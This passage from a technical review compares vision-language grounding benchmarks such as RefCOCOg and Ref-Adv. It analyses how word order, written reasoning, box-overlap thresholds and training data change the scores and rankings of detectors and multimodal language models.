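|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, order | 20.0% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 91.7% | 76.0% |
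| ARO, relations | 50.0% | 58.7% | 64.3% | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| VALSE, relations | 50.0% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 79.5% | 75.3% |
| SugarCrepe, relation replaced | 50.0% | 68.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| What's-Up, spatial relations | 41.7% | 41.8% | 41.4% | 42.1% | 43.2% |

The gains carry over to some other tests but are smaller there. Compared with ordinary training, NegCLIP gained 43 points on ARO's order tests, 16 on its relation tests and 10 on VALSE, another benchmark of altered captions. It gained only 2 points on SugarCrepe and stayed at chance on What's-Up, which uses photographs with controlled layouts to test relations such as left and right.

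MACCO's training contained no swapped captions, so it cannot have learned to recognize them directly. But filling in missing words also teaches a model which captions are fluent, which helps on ARO's order tests, where MACCO led ordinary training by 27 points. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, where fluency no longer helps, the lead was about 1 point, with MACCO averaging 71.1% and ordinary training 69.7%.

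Results on Winoground were similar. MACCO's text score was 32.2%, the same as after ordinary training. Its group score was 8.2%, higher than the 5.9% after ordinary training but lower than the original CLIP's 9.4%. All three group scores are below chance. Li and colleagues attribute the small gains to Winoground's difficulty, which is probably part of the reason but does not explain the small gain on SugarCrepe's swaps.

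They also ran Kamath and colleagues' test of harmless rewordings. When the model only had to rate the original caption above one with a false replacement, MACCO scored 68.3% and CLIP 63.2%. When it also had to rate a harmless rewording above the false caption, the scores fell to 48.5% and 47.2%. MACCO thus lost most of its lead, and it still often failed when a word was replaced by another with the same meaning. It kept its lead when the harmless change was a reordering of phrases, scoring 53.8% against CLIP's 49.7%.

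### Better boxes or better use of the expression?

Yang and colleagues trained multimodal language models to choose among up to five boxes proposed by a detector, answering with a letter instead of writing coordinates. After training on 10,000 such choices from the three RefCOCO datasets, InternVL2.5-8B's score on Ref-Adv (2020) rose from 75.9% to 82.8%, while Qwen2-VL-7B's rose only from 79.8% to 80.6%.

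InternVL2.5-8B gained 6.9 points, more than twice what ViLBERT gained from joint training, but the gain probably has little to do with relations. The model gained 7.1 points on expressions where the head noun is enough to find the target, according to the detector's count, and 6.7 points on the rest. More likely, the detector's boxes fitted better than the ones InternVL2.5-8B had drawn itself, or limiting the choice to five boxes removed some distracting objects.

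A second comparison better isolates the effect of the training data, because the model and the answer format stayed the same. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 82.6% on Ref-Adv (2020) after training on 10,000 choices based on FineCops-Ref, 2.1 points more than after training on the same number from the RefCOCO datasets. FineCops-Ref's expressions come from chains of attributes and relations, so this supports the idea that practice with structured descriptions helps. However, the photographs also differ, and Yang and colleagues do not report the two versions' scores on ordinary RefCOCOg expressions, which would show whether the gain is specific to the rewritten ones.

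They also tried a structural change to detectors that needs no training. A language model extracts the target's head noun, and the detector then ranks boxes by their match with that noun alone. Because the detector has already combined the noun with its context, the noun's representation can still reflect the rest of the phrase. This raised two detectors' scores on FineCops-Ref by 2.4 and 2.9 points but lowered them on Ref-Adv (2020) by 1.6 and 0.4. Pointing out the head noun had helped multimodal language models on both sets. For these detectors, confusion about the head noun was apparently not the main problem with Ref-Adv's rewritten expressions.

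### Reasoning before the answer

A multimodal language model can also use more of an expression without new training if it writes out its reasoning before it gives a box. Dong and colleagues used Ref-Adv-s, the public part of Ref-Adv (2026), to compare a standard model answering directly, the same model prompted to think first, and a separately trained "Thinking" version that reasoned by default.

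| Qwen3-VL model | Direct answer | Prompted to think first | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.5% | 25.2% | 44.4% |
| 4B | 41.9% | 42.5% | 57.6% |
| 8B | 47.2% | 52.3% | 59.5% |
| 30B | 44.0% | 52.1% | 64.1% |
| 32B | 53.4% | 59.0% | 65.6% |
| 235B | 57.3% | 59.3% | 67.1% |

The first two columns compare the same trained model under different prompts. For the 8B model, writing out its reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 5.1 points, or about 58 more correct answers out of 1,142.

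The Thinking version's further 7.2 points are harder to attribute because its training also differed, which may have improved its vision or its ability to draw boxes. There is some sign of better box drawing at 8B, where 46% of the Thinking version's correct boxes also reached an overlap of 0.9, compared with 40% for direct answers. The larger models do not show this difference, so tighter boxes cannot explain the general pattern.

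Prompting models to reason first was also unreliable on its own. It added less than 1 point for the 4B model and 8 points for the 30B model. The older Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 1.6 points on Ref-Adv-s when it reasoned first, but gained 4.2 on the full set. GPT-4o gained 11.4 points on the full set, where it chose among numbered marks. Dong and colleagues report only results with reasoning for the newer Qwen3.5 family, so the effect of reasoning on those models is unknown.

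Dong and colleagues argue that reasoning helps on Ref-Adv (2026) because its expressions require more reasoning, and that on the three older datasets it brings little benefit and can even do harm. The shortcut diagnosis predicts a similar contrast. But a model that already scores about 90% has little to gain from any method, and they give no paired scores for the older datasets.

Even a clear contrast would not show that reasoning improves the use of syntax, because reasoning could also help a model that treats the expression as an unordered list of requirements. Given "the dog on the sofa that is not lying down", a model that reasons in writing can list the dogs and check the place and posture of each, which may help it notice a detail it would otherwise have missed or remember to apply the "not". A model that ignored word order would benefit in the same way, as long as it kept "not" together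 with "lying down". Dong and colleagues observed that models often followed the intended steps and then failed because they misperceived the image or misunderstood the expression, but they did not count the two kinds of error.

Pairs of expressions with the same words but different targets would better test whether reasoning before answering helps models use syntax. If reasoning raised the share of pairs in which a model got both answers right, and helped less on equally difficult images where the words alone identify the target, the gain would probably come from syntax.

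## How the tests change the ranking of systems

A system can become much better at expressions that depend on word order and hardly move in the RefCOCOg ranking, because few test expressions depend on it. Ref-Easy makes up 83.7% of the test set and Ref-Hard the other 16.3%, so

test accuracy = 0.837 × accuracy on Ref-Easy + 0.163 × accuracy on Ref-Hard

Weighting MAttNet's scores on Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard by each subset's share of the test set gives 0.837 × 80.96 + 0.163 × 65.94 = 78.51, the test score that Akula and colleagues report. With these weights, a gain of 6 points on Ref-Hard adds only about 1 point to the test score, as much as a gain of 1.2 points on Ref-Easy.

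In principle, this weighting can rank the wrong system first. A hypothetical system with 95% on Ref-Easy and 50% on Ref-Hard would score 87.7% overall and outrank one with 86% on both, even though it fails on half of the expressions where people need the word order. Whether this happens in practice depends on how unevenly real systems perform on the two parts.

### The four systems of 2020

Among the four systems that Akula's group tested, it hardly happens at all.

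| Test items | Order, best to worst | Leader's margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole RefCOCOg test set | ViLBERT, MAttNet, CMN, GroundNet | 5.1 |
| Ref-Easy | ViLBERT, MAttNet, CMN, GroundNet | 5.0 |
| Ref-Hard | ViLBERT, CMN, MAttNet, GroundNet | 3.4 |
| Ref-Adv (2020) | ViLBERT, MAttNet, CMN, GroundNet | 16.3 |
| Whole test set, words shuffled | MAttNet, ViLBERT, CMN, GroundNet | 3.9 |

On normal text, the ranking changes only on Ref-Hard, where CMN overtakes MAttNet by 2.7 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points if the two systems' errors are independent, so CMN's lead could be due to chance. MAttNet also leads again on the rewritten expressions, by 5 points.

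*How Robust are Model Rankings* (2021) found that better models do not always rank higher, and proposed weighting test items by difficulty. ViLBERT scores highest on both Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard, and GroundNet scores lowest on both, so no weighting of the two parts would change first or last place. CMN would overtake MAttNet only if Ref-Hard received more than 81% of the weight.

The rewritten expressions change the gaps between systems' scores much more than their ranking. ViLBERT leads MAttNet by 5 points on the whole RefCOCOg test set, 6 on Ref-Hard and 16 on the rewritten expressions in Ref-Adv (2020). Someone who chose between the two by RefCOCOg score would have picked the better system, but would have expected less than a third of its lead on the rewrites.

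The ranking seems to change more clearly among closely matched systems. The ViLBERT trained jointly on relational questions is best on both the test set and the rewritten expressions in Ref-Adv (2020). Among the other three versions, the original beats the contrastive version that sums the penalties on the test set, and that version beats the one that uses only the largest penalty. On Ref-Adv, the order of these three is reversed.

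However, the test scores of these three are only 0.9 points apart, and each difference has a standard error of about 0.5. The printed figure for the largest-penalty version is also doubtful, since its scores on the two parts imply 84%. With that score it would be second on both sets, and the only change in the ranking would be that the original and the summed-penalty version trade places.

MAttNet takes the lead on the shuffled test set, but this is not evidence that it is the better system. A system that ignored word order completely would lose nothing from shuffling, so ranking systems by their shuffled scores rewards ignoring word order, which the test is meant to expose. Ranking them by smallest loss, which would put CMN first and ViLBERT last, has the same fault. Ranking them by largest loss would be no better, because it would reward systems for handling odd text badly.

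### Fourteen systems from 2026

The rankings of newer models change much more. *ReferFlow* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares multimodal language models on eight grounding benchmarks, and 14 of the models have scores on both RefCOCOg and Ref-Adv (2026). The Ref-Adv scores appear to come from the public subset, Ref-Adv-s, because Qwen3.5-27B scores 66.7%, close to the 67.3% that Dong and colleagues report on that subset. An equals sign marks a tie.

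| Model | Type | RefCOCOg | Rank | Ref-Adv (2026) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReferFlow 2B | Grounding | 92.9% | 1 | 67.7% | 1 |
| Youtu-VL 4B | General | 92.6% | 2 | 48.5% | 10 |
| WeDetect-Ref 2B | Grounding | 92.1% | 3 | 52.5% | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | General | 90.6% | 4 | 66.7% | 2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | General | 89.8% | 5 | 57.6% | 5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | General | 89.5% | 6 | 49.7% | 9 |
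| LocateAnything 3B | Grounding | 88.9% | 7 | 54.1% | 6 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash 9B | General | 88.7% | 8 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 88.4% | 9= | 59.3% | 3 |
| RegionReasoner 7B | Grounding | 88.4% | 9= | 50.6% | 8 |
| DeepEyes 7B | Grounding | 86.7% | 11= | 45.3% | 11 |
| Rex-Omni 3B | Grounding | 86.7% | 11= | 45.1% | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 84.9% | 13 | 42.5% | 14 |
| Rex-Thinker 7B | Grounding | 83.3% | 14 | 42.8% | 13 |

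Youtu-VL and Qwen3.5-4B are both general-purpose models with 4 billion parameters. Youtu-VL scores 4.2 points higher than Qwen3.5-4B on RefCOCOg but 10.8 points lower on Ref-Adv. Both differences are at least five times their standard error, so the reversal is real. A developer choosing between the two would pick Youtu-VL based on RefCOCOg and Qwen3.5-4B based on Ref-Adv.

A rank correlation summarizes how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Spearman's version takes the difference *d* between each system's two ranks, squares it, and adds up the squares over all *n* systems:

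rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Tied systems share the average of their places, so Qwen3.5-4B ranks 9.5 on RefCOCOg. Its two ranks differ by 6.5, which adds 42.25 to the sum of squared differences. Youtu-VL falls eight places, which adds 64. The sum for all 14 systems is 157, so the rank correlation is 1 − 942 / 2,730, or about 0.65.

RefCOCOg thus predicts the order on Ref-Adv moderately well. For comparison, this table gives the correlations among four of the benchmarks in Gao and colleagues' comparison:

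| | RefCOCO | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCOg | 0.92 | | |
| Ref-Adv (2026) | 0.60 | 0.65 | |
| GroundingME | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

The systems rank in almost the same order on RefCOCO and RefCOCOg, even though RefCOCO's expressions are short and RefCOCOg's are long. Their order on GroundingME, which has long descriptions, tiny targets and deliberate errors, is practically unrelated to that one.

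Ref-Adv's ranking of systems agrees slightly better with RefCOCOg's than with that of GroundingME, the other harder benchmark. If shortcuts on the older datasets were the main cause of the reordering, we would expect the two harder benchmarks to agree with each other better than either agrees with RefCOCOg. There are evidently several kinds of difficulty, and systems that do well on one kind may do poorly on another.

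These correlations are imprecise because they are based on 14 systems. A measured correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The measured correlation falls to 0.57 without ReferFlow, which Gao and colleagues built and which was the best model on every benchmark in the comparison.

The choice of systems matters even more. The correlation between RefCOCOg and Ref-Adv is about 0.95 for the seven models built for grounding, but 0.14 for the seven general-purpose models. Removing Youtu-VL alone raises the second correlation to 0.49. These figures show that some models change places sharply, but they don't show how much a typical ranking would change.

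### Specialists on the look-alike set

Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, ran two specialist models on Ref-Adv-s and compared them with multimodal language models. The specialist models are Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts free text, and DeRIS-B, which marks the target's pixels. The columns show accuracy at three overlap thresholds.

| Model | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
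| Grounding DINO | 19.7% | 17.2% | 10.7% |
| DeRIS-B | 28.3% | 22.2% | 12.8% |
| Nemotron-Omni-30B | 51.5% | 9.5% | 3.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 52.1% | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 60.0% | 51.4% | 33.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.7% | 53.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65.1% | 55.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.0% | 55.6% | 34.2% |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the best multimodal models find the target two to three times as often as the specialists. Grounding DINO did no better than two multimodal models that were given "the one" in place of every expression, which scored 21% to 23% on the full Ref-Adv (2026) in a test by Dong and colleagues. Grounding DINO draws good boxes, but usually around the wrong object. More than half of its correct boxes also pass the 0.9 threshold, about the same share as for Qwen3.5-397B, so loose boxes do not explain its low score.

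Whether Grounding DINO's rank changed dramatically depends on which version Sato and colleagues used, and they do not say. The largest model in *Grounding DINO* (2023) scores 90.6% on the RefCOCO validation set after training on the three standard datasets, which would put it level with Qwen3.5-4B, at 90.1% in Gao and colleagues' comparison. A smaller Grounding DINO without that training scores only 50.4%. If Sato and colleagues used a version without RefCOCO training, it would have been far behind on both benchmarks, and its rank would not have changed.

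DeRIS-B also lacks a matching RefCOCO figure. *DeRIS* (Dai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.05% on the RefCOCO validation set for the larger DeRIS-7B, but that figure measures how well the marked areas overlap the true ones, not the share of targets found. The share of correct targets could be even higher than the overlap score, so subtracting 28.3% from 84.05% would be meaningless.

Dai and colleagues offer a clue to why such a model might fail on look-alikes. They separated the part of the system that outlines objects from the part that interprets the image and text together, and strengthened each separately. Better outlining raised the overlap score by 1.2 points, and better interpretation raised it by 12.9. The system often outlined the right object as one of its best candidates but chose another. This suggests a weakness in interpretation, but that includes recognizing attributes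 and knowing what words mean, as well as handling syntax.

Sato and colleagues attribute the specialists' low scores to the complex and often negated language in Ref-Adv, but they do not break down the specialists' results to test this. They do break down the results for Qwen3.6-35B, and negation does not seem to hurt it. It scored 57.5% on the 457 negated expressions and 48.7% on the other 685, averaged over the three thresholds. The negated expressions may have larger or clearer targets, which could explain the higher score. Still, a model that only matches words ought to make mistakes on expressions like "not lying down", and Qwen3.6-35B does not show this weakness.

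### Training on the benchmark

Training data can strongly affect a model's ranking even when its design stays the same. The small version of Grounding DINO scores 50.4% on RefCOCO validation when trained without the RefCOCO datasets, 74.0% when they are included in the training mix, and 89.2% after further training on them alone. The total gain of 39 points is more than four times the gap between the best and worst of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues compared on RefCOCO.

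Some of that gain is legitimate, because the model learns what people mean by phrases like "guy on left". It also learns which objects the collectors tended to choose and how the annotators drew their boxes, which helps much less on other benchmarks. *An Open and Comprehensive Pipeline for Unified Object Grounding and Detection* (2024) lists almost the same pair of scores, 50.8% before the further training and 89.2% after it. It also notes that the original developers did not release their training details, so readers may be unable to tell exactly what training produced the score, even for a well-known model.

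ReferFlow was also trained on the three RefCOCO datasets, which supplied about 320,000 of its 1.6 million supervised training examples. Differences in training data could explain part of the gap between Youtu-VL and Qwen3.5-4B on RefCOCOg, but this is a guess, because Gao and colleagues do not list what the other models were trained on.

Sato and colleagues' results on RefCOCO+ are similarly puzzling. Averaged over the three thresholds, Qwen3.6-35B leads Gemma-4-31B by 13.7 points on the RefCOCO+ validation set but by only 2.8 on Ref-Adv-s. If Ref-Adv-s were just a harder test of the same ability, the lead would probably not shrink this much. Familiarity with RefCOCO-style data could explain the change, as could differences in the two models' visual strengths.

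### Scores near the top

RefCOCOg can still separate recent models statistically, although Li and colleagues argue that the RefCOCO datasets no longer can because these models exceed 90% on them. The 14 models' scores span 9.6 points on RefCOCOg and 25.2 on Ref-Adv. With RefCOCOg's 9,602 expressions, the standard error of a difference between two models at 90% is about 0.4 points. With the 1,142 expressions in Ref-Adv-s, it is about 2 points at the models' typical scores. RefCOCOg can therefore detect smaller differences relative to the range of scores.

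A better objection is that the differences between systems may be repeatable without reflecting differences in grounding ability. When a model fails on only 8% of the items, wrong labels and ambiguous phrases may account for a good share of its failures. Dong and colleagues note that earlier work found errors in the labels of the standard datasets. A model that has learned the annotators' habits can gain a point or two on such items without getting better at grounding.

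Very hard test sets can make rankings unreliable by pushing most scores close to chance. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the items that a chosen language model found easy, trying 18 models as the filter on four language datasets. On MNLI, an implication task where guessing gives about 33%, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. With scores so close together, a few items could change a model's rank, and the order depended heavily on which model had served as the filter.

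Phang and colleagues also found that the filters disproportionately kept items on which human annotators disagreed. Neither Ref-Adv set used such a filter, and scores on both are spread widely enough to separate strong systems from weak ones. At the bottom of the 2026 ranking, though, four models score within 3 points of each other, and their order could easily be due to chance.

### Loose boxes and numbered marks

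Loose boxes can also change a system's rank. Nemotron-Omni-30B is nearly level with InternVL3.5-8B at the standard threshold of 0.5, but at 0.9 it scores 3.6% to InternVL's 22.4%, below even the two specialists. Some of Nemotron's errors at 0.5 may also be slightly loose boxes around the right object. If so, the standard score understates how often it chose correctly.

The ranking of the top systems also depends on the threshold, for reasons unrelated to how the models interpret the expression. Qwen3.5-397B leads Qwen3.6-35B by 2.9 points at a threshold of 0.5 but trails it by 2.1 at 0.9.

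GPT-4o's rank on the full Ref-Adv (2026) is an extreme example of how the choice of threshold affects rankings. The model scores 63.7% at a threshold of 0.5, the highest of the 13 models that Dong and colleagues tested. On their average over a range of thresholds, it scores 34.1%, and InternVL-3-78B leads with 41.2%. If each model is ranked by its better result, with or without written reasoning, GPT-4o falls from first place at 0.5 to eighth on the average.

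Both of GPT-4o's ranks are misleading because it chose among numbered marks instead of drawing boxes. This spared it the work of locating objects, which most of the other models had to do. A separate program, Semantic-SAM, outlined the marked objects, so it is the source of any outlines too loose for strict thresholds. Comparing GPT-4o fairly with InternVL-3-78B would require giving both the same marks.

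The ranking also depends on whether the models write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, InternVL-3-78B is first at the 0.5 overlap threshold with 54.6%, and GPT-4o is sixth with 52.3%. The top system on this benchmark therefore changes with the prompt and the overlap threshold, even though the images and expressions stay the same.

### When a model helps write the test

GPT-4o drafted most of the expressions in Ref-Adv (2026), which probably gives it an advantage on that benchmark. People rejected most of its drafts, but rejecting drafts could not add differences between objects that GPT-4o had missed.

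Phang and colleagues found the reverse effect in their filtered datasets, which were disproportionately hard for the model used to filter them. The two results are compatible because filtering keeps the items that the model gets wrong, while a model that writes items describes what it has detected.

People wrote 1,000 of the 5,000 expressions, and GPT-4o helped write the rest. Dong and colleagues could use this split to estimate how much GPT-4o's role affected its lead over the other models, but they do not report separate scores. If the lead were smaller on the expressions people wrote, that role would be a likely reason.

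### One name, several scores

A ranking that combines results from several papers can be wrong if the papers use the same name for different versions of a model. Gao and colleagues list Qwen3-VL-2B at 42.5% on Ref-Adv. On Ref-Adv-s, Dong and colleagues report 23.5% for the standard version answering directly and 44.4% for the separately trained "Thinking" version. The 42.5% figure probably belongs to the Thinking version. The difference between the two versions is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the whole ranking.

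Discrepancies are smaller for most other models, but they still exceed many of the gaps between models adjacent in the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B scores 67.3% in Dong and colleagues' results, 66.7% in Gao and colleagues' and 64.3% in Sato and colleagues'. When Sato's group reran Qwen3.5-397B, its average over the three thresholds rose from the published 52.6% to 53.7%. That 1.1-point change is larger than the published score's lead over either of the next two models in their comparison, which score 52.4% and 52.2%.

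On GroundingME, Li and colleagues report 3.3% for InternVL3.5-8B with step-by-step reasoning off, while Gao and colleagues list 11.8%. Reasoning is one possible cause of the difference, since turning it on raised scores by 4.7 to 7.4 points for the models Li's group tested both ways. A different prompt or coordinate format could also contribute.

One model's score on the full Ref-Adv (2026) is not directly comparable with another's on the public subset, Ref-Adv-s, because the two sets contain different mixtures of items. About 40% of the expressions in Ref-Adv-s contain a negation, compared with 21% in the full set.

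### What a fair ranking would report

A ranking meant to show how well systems use word order should include scores on Ref-Hard and its rewrites as well as on the whole RefCOCOg test set. Neither Gao's nor Sato's group reports these scores for current models. The whole-set score is still useful because most ordinary expressions resemble Ref-Easy.

If systems got credit only for solving both the original expression and its rewrite, first place among the 2020 systems could change. ViLBERT could have solved 43% to 71% of the pairs, and MAttNet 21% to 55%. Because these ranges overlap, the researchers would need to publish the answers to individual items to show which system comes first.

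Benchmarks should score choosing the object and drawing the box separately. One way is to match each predicted box to the annotated object it overlaps most, count the choice as correct if that object is the target, and then report the average overlap for the correct choices. The two scores would show whether Nemotron picks the wrong object in nearly half of the cases or often draws a loose box around the right one.

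Systems should also be compared under the same conditions, with all of them given the same candidate objects or none, and with reasoning on for all or off for all. The ranking should mark which models have trained on the RefCOCO datasets. Where developers do not disclose this, leaving the entry blank would be more honest than giving an unqualified rank.

Detecting small differences between models requires comparing them on the same items. Sato and colleagues found that models' errors are correlated because they tend to fail on the same expressions. The correlation is 0.47 between models from different families and 0.63 within a family. For two models scoring around 65% on Ref-Adv-s, accounting for this correlation lowers the standard error of their difference from about 2.0 points to 1.5 across families and 1.2 within one. Even then, the four Qwen3.5 models that Dong and colleagues tested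 cannot be ranked, because their scores range only from 66.7% to 68.0% despite enormous differences in size.

A ranking could also take into account whether a system finds the other objects that a description mentions. Gao and colleagues built a benchmark of 10,000 step-by-step queries to test this. In one example, the model has to find a man at a chessboard, then the woman beside him, and finally the scoresheet she is using. Before ReferFlow, Rex-Omni was best at finding the objects at all steps, with 51.2% against 47.8% for Qwen3.5-27B. Scoring only the final target reverses their order, with Qwen3.5-27B ahead by 44.5% to 41.1%.

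The queries list the steps in order, so the models do not have to work out the structure of one complex phrase. But Gao and colleagues added a control that most word-shuffling experiments lack. They shuffled the steps both in queries where later steps refer back to earlier ones and in queries where each step stands alone. The share of queries with every step correct fell to nearly zero for most models when steps referred back, but barely changed when each step stood alone, a difference that general sensitivity to rearranged input cannot explain.
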